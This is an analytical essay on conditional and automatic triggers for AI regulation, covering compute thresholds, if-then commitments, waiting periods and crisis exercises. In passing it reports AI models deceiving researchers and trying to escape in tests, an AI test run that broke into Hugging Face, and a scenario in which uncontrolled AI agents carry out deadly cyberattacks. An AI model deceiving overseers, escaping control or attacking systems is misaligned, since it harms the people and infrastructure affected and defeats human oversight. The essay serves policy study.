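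Critics said the payout was too small and came too late. In the bank's defence, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases when the outbreak met the criteria, or 0.62% of the world total. By that count the money came early in their own epidemics, though countries with few tests miss many cases. Donors had paid $107.2 million for the cover, less than the countries received. Still, a rule that delays any payment for twelve weeks is poorly suited to a disease whose cases can double within a week.

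The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing. Michael Bennett, a World Bank official, told Strohecker that payouts required a set number of confirmed cases or deaths "in more than one country", and only a handful of people had died across the border in Uganda.

Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, argue that critics should have focused on this definition of a qualifying event instead of the complicated formula. The trigger worked as its designers intended, which was to cover epidemics that spread across borders. That account of the error is fair, but it makes the error more serious, because a fund inspired by Ebola excluded a very large Ebola outbreak that stayed mostly in one country. The fund's separate cash reserve, which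 a committee could release at its discretion, paid $61.4 million towards this outbreak and an earlier one.

Madhav and colleagues suspect that the growth test was a compromise between poor countries, which wanted money early, and investors, who wanted proof that an epidemic was still getting worse. They advise keeping triggers simple and easy to verify, and testing them on imagined events as well as past ones, including events that should not set them off. They also warn that a government close to a threshold might do less to control a disease, and that an official might declare an emergency more or less readily if the declaration releases money. A threshold for AI models could create similar incentives for developers.

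### What an official may decide

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, so opponents of a trigger can argue that Congress has given that power to whoever certifies that the trigger's condition has been met. The Supreme Court rejected an early version of this argument in *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States* (1813). Britain and France had both been interfering with American shipping. The law at issue, passed in 1810, provided that if one of them stopped and the president proclaimed it, an expired import ban would apply again to the other unless it also stopped within three months.

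President James Madison proclaimed in November 1810 that France had complied. The ban on Britain took effect again on February 2, 1811, and officials seized the *Aurora*'s cargo when it reached New Orleans from Liverpool that month. The owner's lawyer objected that the law gave a proclamation the force of legislation. The court saw no reason why Congress could not revive a law "either expressly or conditionally".

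Madison's finding was doubtful because he had relied on a French promise, and France kept seizing American ships. In 1809 he had reopened trade with Britain by proclamation after a deal with its envoy, but the British government then disavowed the deal. A federal court declined to decide whether that earlier proclamation rested on a mistake, because the judgement belonged to the president. A lawful trigger can therefore take effect on a wrong finding, and the courts may do little to correct it.

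Later laws left more to officials' judgement. The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, coffee, tea and some other goods free of duty. It required the president to suspend this exemption for any country whose own duties he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Congress had set the replacement duties in advance, such as three cents a pound on coffee. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the president was merely Congress's agent in finding that the triggering event had occurred. Two justices disagreed on this point. They accepted the 1810 law because it defined the event, but thought the words "he may deem" in the 1890 act let the president decide policy.

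In *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that also let the president calculate the size of the response. He could change a duty by up to 50% to equalise production costs at home and abroad, but only after the Tariff Commission had investigated and held a hearing. President Calvin Coolidge had raised the duty on barium dioxide by the full 50%, from four cents a pound to six. The court upheld the law because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for him to follow.

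The court kept this test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. It held, by six votes to three, that Congress must make the general policy and the limits of the power clear, and must give more guidance when a power affects the whole economy. It also allowed a private company to calculate the figures, since the commission made the final decision. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the dissenters, called the scheme little more than a blank check. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote that delegating power to an agency outside the president's control would raise a serious problem.

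A trigger is therefore legally safest when the statute defines the event and specifies the action. A vaguer trigger may survive a court challenge if the statute states a policy and sets limits. Legislators who distrust the president might want an independent agency or an officer of Congress to certify a danger, but *Bowsher* rules out the officer, and Kavanaugh's opinion casts doubt on the agency.

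### When a trigger can replace political will

A measure with an automatic trigger needs no later political will when stopping the trigger takes more agreement than letting it run. The spending cuts of 2013 took effect because the parties could not agree on an alternative, the same deadlock that had caused the committee to fail. When a law has an expiry date, deadlock ends it instead, as happened in 2015 when supporters of section 215 could not renew it. The 2011 law behind the spending cuts was also hard to evade because its condition was a missed date, which needed no interpretation. Missing the deadline in the cyber reporting law, by contrast, had no automatic effect.

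The dispute shifts to certification when the indicator requires judgement or the certifying body has a stake in the answer. A president who opposes a measure can decline to find that a danger exists, and the 1809 case suggests that judges would be reluctant to make that finding themselves. Congress can reduce this risk by setting a deadline for the finding and having the measure take effect if none is made by then. This makes false alarms more likely, so it best suits measures that impose little burden or can be reversed.

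In the earlier worked example, a trigger can miss many threats and still be worth having, provided that the legislature remains ready to act on the ones it misses. Suppose the trigger detects only half of real threats, but always brings in a tailored measure when it fires. The legislature handles the other half as before, acting 70% of the time and passing a crude law in half of those cases. The expected loss is then about 23.5, compared with 26 for acting now and 28.95 for waiting without a trigger. If the trigger also fires in a tenth of the cases where there is no threat, the loss rises to 24.9. If it fires in a fifth of them, the loss reaches 26.3, which is slightly worse than acting now.

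An organised group that expects to lose from an automatic trigger will try to get it repealed. Repealing a safety measure just after a disaster has set it off would be awkward, so opponents have a better chance in the years beforehand, when few people are paying attention and they can ask for a higher threshold or a later date. Congress, for example, moved its deficit targets in 1987, before the hardest cuts were due. A trigger for a distant danger would have to survive many more years of such requests, and its supporters would need to stay organised throughout.

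## Conditional rules for AI

AI companies promised to restrain dangerous models under set conditions before any legislature wrote such conditions into law. In these if-then commitments, a developer promises to take a stated precaution if an AI system reaches a stated capability. Europe, California and New York have since passed laws that impose duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model.

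### Promises with a condition attached

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, helped to popularise conditional rules for AI. Karnofsky (2024) gave their basic form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with a delay if the mitigations are not ready. X might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and Y might be security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model.

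People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed if-then frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by the Paris summit of 2025. Transformer reported on a group of researchers who wanted governments to do something similar, with a "blueprint" matching possible conditions to policy responses.

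An if-then commitment sets the grounds for a later decision in advance, which is much of what Adner and Levinthal thought a real option needs. But the company that makes the commitment usually also runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the commitment.

### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place first. Later versions still tied safeguards to capability thresholds, but Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that they let Anthropic lower the required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without them.

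By early 2026 it was becoming hard to tell whether Anthropic's models had crossed the next thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4.6 under its existing level of safeguards. But he wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the process behind such decisions was breaking down and might not lead to the right decision for a later model.

Version 3.0 of the policy, published that February, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. It separated the precautions Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. The company still expected to delay development if it was ahead of its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports, with outside review of some. Anthropic explained the changes by saying that tests near the thresholds had been ambiguous,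 that governments had acted slowly, and that no company could implement some of the strictest safeguards alone.

These reasons are serious, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint unless somebody verifies and enforces it. Anthropic's revision fits that argument well.

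Anthropic can still choose to hold back, as it did in November 2026, when it delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders had no stated condition to check the decision against.

The risk reports are only a partial substitute for such a condition. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR later studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said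 the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but without the evidence the public cannot check whether a threshold is near.

The online essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes holding companies to the conditions people would probably have written in 2020, such as pausing if models appeared deceptive or misaligned. Models have since behaved in these ways, and development has continued. This may be partly because people have learned that mild deception in a test is less alarming than it sounded in 2020. It could also be because people reinterpret a condition when honoring it would require a sacrifice.

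### Training compute as a legal threshold

Developers measure training compute in operations, the calculations a computer performs during training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce the risks. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and apply most duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

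These thresholds are true triggers, and the laws also give if-then commitments some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their capability thresholds and the corresponding safeguards (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The EU's code of practice asks signatories to define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached. But in both places the developer largely chooses its own thresholds, and California lets it revise them if it publishes the change and a justification.

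Compute is a convenient indicator because a developer can estimate it before training starts, without judging how dangerous the model will be. But it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The LessWrong user backslashN reports that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

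Suppose one developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and another uses better methods to reach the same hacking ability with 6 × 10²⁵. California's law treats only the first as a frontier model, so only its developer must publish a transparency report before releasing it. The EU's threshold covers both, but equally capable models may soon fall below it. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below the EU's threshold.

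California's threshold fails only partly, because a company that has trained one model above it probably still needs a safety framework, though its smaller models escape the duties that apply to each frontier model. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, but it would also cover harmless ones. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of Parliament, and can designate a model below it. In California, a state agency must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. Keeping California's trigger accurate therefore depends on later political will, which a trigger is supposed to make unnecessary.

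OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better training methods. But Kaplan points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a developer could stop pretraining at the limit and still make its model more capable.

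### Tests, incidents and job losses

| Indicator | Who measures it | How people could game or dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer | Better methods reach the same ability with less |
| Pretraining loss | The developer | Later training adds abilities it does not measure |
| Capability tests | Developers, government testers, outside evaluators | A half-hearted test finds less; experts disagree about the threshold |
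| Incident reports | The developer, which reports to an agency | Narrow definitions; incidents that nobody notices |
| Job losses | Employers and statistical agencies | Nobody can be sure that AI was the cause |
| Compute spent on research | The developer, possibly with auditors | Relabelling research as safety or product work |

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they are becoming less reliable, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The researchers estimate, mostly from software tasks, that the task length at which models succeed half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer that tests only twice a year could miss a threefold increase in that length between tests.

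Companies' published thresholds also differ substantially, and Mengesha and colleagues find no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. That uncertainty can discourage caution. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared climate disaster. When they didn't know exactly where the danger point lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. A badly set threshold can cause false alarms, which create pressure to relax the rule, or miss real dangers and let harm build up.

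An incident is harder to explain away than a test score, but a trigger based on incidents depends on how the law defines them. California's SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Yet SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, so it excluded a break-in that could have served as a warning without anyone being hurt. Wiener, the law's author, called the omission a mistake.

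For job losses, the nearest proposal in Congress is a bill that Senators Hawley and Warner introduced in November 2025. It would require large employers to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. This would create an indicator but not a trigger, because no benefit or tax would start at a set number of layoffs. A trigger would be easy to draft but hard to administer. If employers had to pay when AI layoffs passed a threshold, they would have a reason to blame the economy, while a company hoping to impress investors might exaggerate AI's role. A trigger based on overall unemployment would avoid disputes about causes but would also take effect in ordinary recessions.

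The newer idea in the last row of the table comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Companies would log every computing job and limit the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra audits could hold the error to about 6%.

Any such limit needs a definition of capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than let companies relabel research to escape the limit. Counting everything would be simplest, but then companies couldn't put their spare computing power into safety research.

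### China's emergency tiers

China has added AI to the emergency system it already uses for earthquakes and epidemics. In February 2025, its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the country's general emergency law in dividing the work into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

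China therefore does not have to invent its chain of command during a crisis, as American officials partly did in June 2026. But the severity levels classify incidents already happening, which is of limited use if a model has been copied and cannot be recalled. Zhang and colleagues also find that China's AI rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security, although regulators now acknowledge catastrophic misuse and loss of control as risks. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and adopt if-then policies, which would fill in the first two phases.

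A voluntary Chinese framework already resembles a set of conditional rules. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, proposed "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines" that can lead to limits on a model's development or release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication, but it has not published the results.

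### A wait before the next generation

One rule in Amodei's proposed law would take effect without anyone first finding that a model is dangerous. A developer would have to wait before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

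The rule has a practical advantage over most triggers because delay is the default. If officials could not agree, the wait would stay in place, whereas under the June 2026 order they had to act before a release or lose their chance. Someone would still have to decide which improvements are significant. A developer could try to split one large advance into several small ones, or argue that routine coding help does not count as improving a successor.

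Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects a modest effect even if the wait applies to every improvement. He estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar result for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The delay is limited because a developer can keep working with its previous, only slightly weaker model during the wait. The two estimates are not independent, because both rely on forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

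Amodei wrote earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would not provide that, so much would depend on whether the agency was willing to extend it. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. Gould and Bostock estimate the effect of the 14-day version at 37 days if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

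### The case for a speed limit in theory

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), two economists at MIT, work out in *Technology Speed Limits* when a rule of this general kind is the best available. They model a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad for society. People learn which it is by using the technology and by letting time pass. Scaling up is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gives less weight to the harm to society, or more to the gains.

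Suppose that in each of two periods, society gains 1 from deploying a good technology and loses 3 from deploying a bad one, and the chance of a good one is 80%. Everyone learns the truth after the first period, and the second period's results count for 90% as much. Deploying at once is worth 0.2 now and 0.18 later, or 0.38 in total. Waiting and then deploying only a good technology is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. But a firm that bears a third of the harm values immediate deployment at 1.14 and waiting at 0.72, so it will deploy at once unless it is made to wait.

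An adaptive speed limit solves this by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as it learns. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. In the example, the cap is zero in the first period and rises in the second only if the news is good.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule has a better worst case, whatever the firm privately learns and however its interests differ from society's within the model. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator can't do better than its own preferred path. The harder part of the proof covers a better-informed firm. That firm is more eager than society to scale up, so if it goes slower than the cap allows, its caution benefits society too.

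The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to the rule. It shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has the best worst case and is time-consistent. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator, reconsidering at any later point, never finds a replacement that does at least as well in every case and better in some. In the example, a fixed two-period ban is not time-consistent because the regulator would want to lift it after good news. Other rules match the speed limit's worst case but pay the firm to scale up when it would rather stop, and the regulator would later want to cancel those payments.

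The result gives some support to Amodei's proposal to let an agency adjust the wait, though not to any particular number of days. But it depends on conditions that often don't hold in politics. The regulator's goals never change in the model, so the theorem does not cover a new president with different aims or an agency that gives in to lobbying. The model also has only one firm, whereas Anthropic weakened its promise to pause partly because of its rivals. Finally, the regulator must be able to observe a single level of technology and enforce a cap on it. Training compute was supposed to provide that measure, but it seems it no longer does, based on Kaplan's figures.

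## Should AI safety measures wait for a warning event?

Most proposed AI safety measures have no automatic trigger, so governments still have to decide how much to do before a warning shot. Some researchers want early action because the ability to restrain AI may disappear. Others would build government expertise now and leave strict rules for later, or prepare proposals for the next crisis. Some writers doubt that a warning shot would produce a sensible response.

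### Acting early because options expire

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that by the time a government decides to restrain AI, it may no longer be able to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI. He has in mind a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power. To enforce it, governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research into training strong models with less computing power, and inspect one another's sites.

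Barnett describes fifteen developments that would make this harder, ten of them technical. One is the spread of chips. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and a few factories make nearly all the best chips, but smuggling and ordinary sales are putting more chips elsewhere. Another is algorithmic progress, the discovery of better training methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take ten chips in a little over six years at the slower rate, or in about twenty months at the faster one.

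Copying is another problem. Training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the best open models are only about one terabyte in size. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer has no known way to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

The other five developments are political. Society may come to depend on AI, companies may gain influence, states may refuse inspection or hesitate to punish violations, and relations between the major powers may worsen. Barnett rates nine of the ten technical developments as difficult or almost impossible to reverse, but three of the five political ones as reversible.

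These ratings are his own judgements, but the contrast is plausible. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, whereas nobody can take back a model once it is published. Still, even a reversible obstacle can block action during the few weeks that matter, as the president's opposition did in September 2026.

The argument's main weakness is that nobody knows where the points of no return are, as Barnett admits. He takes this as a reason to act before the signs are clear. But the same reasoning would have supported acting in any earlier year, and a government can't use it to determine whether it is already too late to act. A limit on training compute may already be failing, since Anthropic built some of its leading models of 2026 with less compute than the level at which California's law applies. Early restrictions would also reduce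 the flexibility that Rinehart wants regulators to keep.

Barnett replies that he is asking for inexpensive preparations, not an immediate halt. Governments would protect whistleblowers, control exports of chipmaking equipment, make developers report capabilities and incidents, and require new chips to reveal their location. Compulsory reporting is inexpensive enough to justify without a warning. The chip measures could be more burdensome than he suggests, because a chip would stop working if it could not confirm its location, and small buyers might have to rent computing power from large cloud companies.

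### Building capacity and regulating later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, share Barnett's aim of keeping options open but oppose strict limits for now. Their case has four premises:

- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- A technology with large military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
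- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on being ready to regulate. Rinehart's advice to wait would then apply to adopting rules, but not to building the institutions that will have to write them.

Winter and Bullock's list includes reports to a federal agency, independent audits, whistleblower protection, better security at AI companies and a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They think the burden on companies would be small. For example, a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding that the American equivalent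 receives, and they think even that is far too little.

They answer four objections. The first is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians can supervise agencies, and that most of the proposals provide information and staff rather than powers to restrict AI. The second is that flexible agency rules weaken democratic control. They accept that there is a trade-off, but think an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic and undemocratic steps in an emergency.

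Winter and Bullock take the danger of deliberate abuse more seriously. They find earlier writing on how governments could use control of advanced AI to concentrate power largely convincing, so they left expanded emergency powers off their list. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to illustrate how officials can turn such powers on a company they dislike, though they grant that a real emergency might call for the same powers. Some people think that private standards could provide most of the protection needed. Winter and Bullock favour private standards too, but point out that an industry group cannot force a reckless company to comply, and that the main proposals for private regulation rely on a competent public office to license the regulators.

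Leaving out emergency powers could leave officials without clear authority to stop a dangerous model, even if they understood it perfectly. Two months after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department faced roughly this problem and stretched an export control law to withdraw Anthropic's models.

Governments that have the capacity to act may also lack the will to use it. Winter and Bullock suggest that regulation could become politically inevitable once severe risks appear, but British ministers had the legal power to impose restrictions in February 2020 and did not use it for weeks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in crisis exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used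 FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for cyberattacks.

The officials could not reliably test FlowGPT and depended on its developer's own account of the risks, which supports the case for public expertise. But their governments had publicly backed and funded the developer. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset, and better tests would not have changed that. Expertise also needs political support to survive, as the American testing center's loss of staff and independence in 2026 shows.

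The earlier worked example shows how much Barnett's approach depends on the government's capacity to regulate. Suppose there is a 40% chance that chips will have spread too far for the measure to work by the time a warning comes, in which case the government does nothing. Removing this risk lowers the expected loss by about 3.6 for a prepared government, which adopts the measure 90% of the time and seldom in crude form. It lowers the loss by only about 0.4 for an unprepared government, which acts 70% of the time and passes a crude law in half of those cases. Keeping chips traceable therefore helps much more if the government is also learning how to regulate well.

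### Preparing proposals for the next crisis

A capable agency still needs legislators to choose a sound proposal when they finally act. gabsherm hypothesizes that advocates concerned about AI would have more influence in a crisis if they did more to prepare, by spending years getting to know congressional staff and circulating proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation. They would also explain the problem in advance, so that industry's account isn't the only one available when a crisis comes.

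The strongest objection comes from the essay's own evidence. gabsherm concedes that the PATRIOT Act, the 2008 rescue and the cyber reporting law all came from relationships inside government, so an advocacy group without that access could prepare just as carefully and be ignored. The reply is that outsiders can work through insiders, which is why gabsherm puts so much weight on congressional staff. That is reasonable advice, but the evidence so far comes from insiders who succeeded, so it remains a hypothesis that outsiders can do the same.

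In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding global rules are close to impossible while the United States and China compete for an advantage. They want diplomats to draft treaties now for use after a crisis. Their precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases called HFCs. A US-led draft was ready years before enough governments would agree to it.

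Such a draft would settle the main obligations in advance, contain parts that governments could combine to suit different crises, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement. Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to set up emergency communication lines, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

They compare three crises to see when this kind of preparation helps. The 2008 crash hurt all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had ways to work together. New international capital rules and the Financial Stability Board followed. WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little international governance followed because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19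 also led to few lasting international arrangements, because governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most useful when the harm is undeniable and falls equally on the major powers, in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. They draw these conditions from three cases, which are too few to test them. The conditions are also hard to meet. If one country used AI to attack another, for example, the harm would be unequal and the blame disputed. The argument for drafting a treaty anyway is that it takes little work, so even a small chance of using it may justify the effort. But drafts become outdated, and a treaty built around compute limits would need regular revision.

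### The ethics of using a disaster

If Coffee is right that reform passes mainly after a disaster, people who want reform have something to gain from one. Wilkinson and colleagues say they do not consider crises desirable. One ethical objection is that it is wrong to hope strangers will suffer so that a law will pass. Another is that advocates who expect small harms to be politically useful may put less effort into preventing them, even though the people harmed never agreed to serve as a warning.

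Preparing for a crisis does not by itself deserve this criticism. A hospital that plans for a train crash isn't hoping for one, and neither is a legislator who drafts an incident reporting law while also trying to prevent incidents. The harder case is a measure that would not have helped the victims. After September 11, for example, Congress approved delayed-notice searches, which police then used mostly in drug cases.

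Advocates can reduce the danger that a disaster will be used to justify unrelated measures by publishing their proposals beforehand and explaining which harms each would prevent. People could then judge the proposals while they are calm, and notice if somebody later attaches one to a disaster it would not have prevented, though this would not stop a determined politician from exploiting grief.

### Doubts about warning shots

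The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, advises against waiting for an alarming event, first because warnings may never be clear. AI systems have already deceived researchers and tried to escape, but mostly in contrived tests, where observers can say that the system was weak or playing a role.

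*The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, before the technology justifies it. The public rightly dismisses the early alarm, then keeps dismissing it as the technology improves. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for saying a chatbot was sentient.

A clear disaster could also lead people to the wrong conclusion. By the supplement's reasoning, an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker system. If terrorists used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI for defence.

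The supplement's example of a bad response is COVID-19. Even the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory might have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But in August 2025, such research was continuing largely without new limits, and the subject had become more partisan.

The supplement acknowledges that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence. As a precedent, it cites the American overthrow of Iraq's government after September 11. Officials who already wanted to overthrow that government used the attacks as a justification, although Iraq had not carried them out. This shows that prepared people can use a shock for their own purposes, but also why the ethical objection matters.

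These doubts are also a problem for the supplement's advice to act now, since a government that can't respond sensibly to a disaster may do no better without one. The supplement replies that concern can grow in other ways, perhaps through a new invention, a social effect of AI or the book itself. The alarm of September 2026 gives this some support. Fortune (2026) compared Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with earlier warnings, including the departures of Geoffrey Hinton from Google in 2023 and Ilya Sutskever from OpenAI in 2024. Coxon was far less famous than Hinton or Sutskever, but his warning had a greater immediate effect.

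The response to Coxon's warning suggests that early alarms do not always dull later ones. But he spoke after a summer of break-ins by AI models, so the response does not show what a warning can achieve without such events. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), published before the break-ins, found little strong evidence that the 2023 statement on extinction and other prominent warnings had increased public interest in AI regulation.

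### How voters respond to an incident

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to rate each message as they heard it. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

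The second script replaced those warnings with an account of the OpenAI test that led to an attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like speculation in the first round now seemed plausible to them.

This suggests that a concrete incident persuades people whom experts do not. But the tests had no control group, and Engagious gives no sample size. The second script also had other changes to its arguments and acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

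Participants in the first round had already supported all six proposed policies, including federal testing, incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The incident therefore seems to have changed beliefs about the danger more than support for the policies.

Polling supports the same conclusion. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on June 10 and 11, before the break-ins became public. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, also found broad support for regulation, with no clear link to political ideology. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk, but a survey of existing attitudes can't show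 whether an incident would increase support.

If most voters already favour AI rules, a warning event may matter mainly by making the issue more urgent to them and to politicians. Popular support without that urgency has not been enough for gun control. Nearly all Americans favour background checks, but Congress has still not required them for every sale.

### How officials respond in exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested officials and analysts more directly. Girven counts 52 runs of its two-hour AI crisis exercises across nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four of these exercises, which began in spring 2025. Players acted as senior National Security Council members after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside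 anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

In the first half, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they wanted an assertive response to deter action against Taiwan. If an AI agent was acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once. Some steps made sense to the players whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also wanted a detailed response plan written before the crisis, but thought the government didn't have one.

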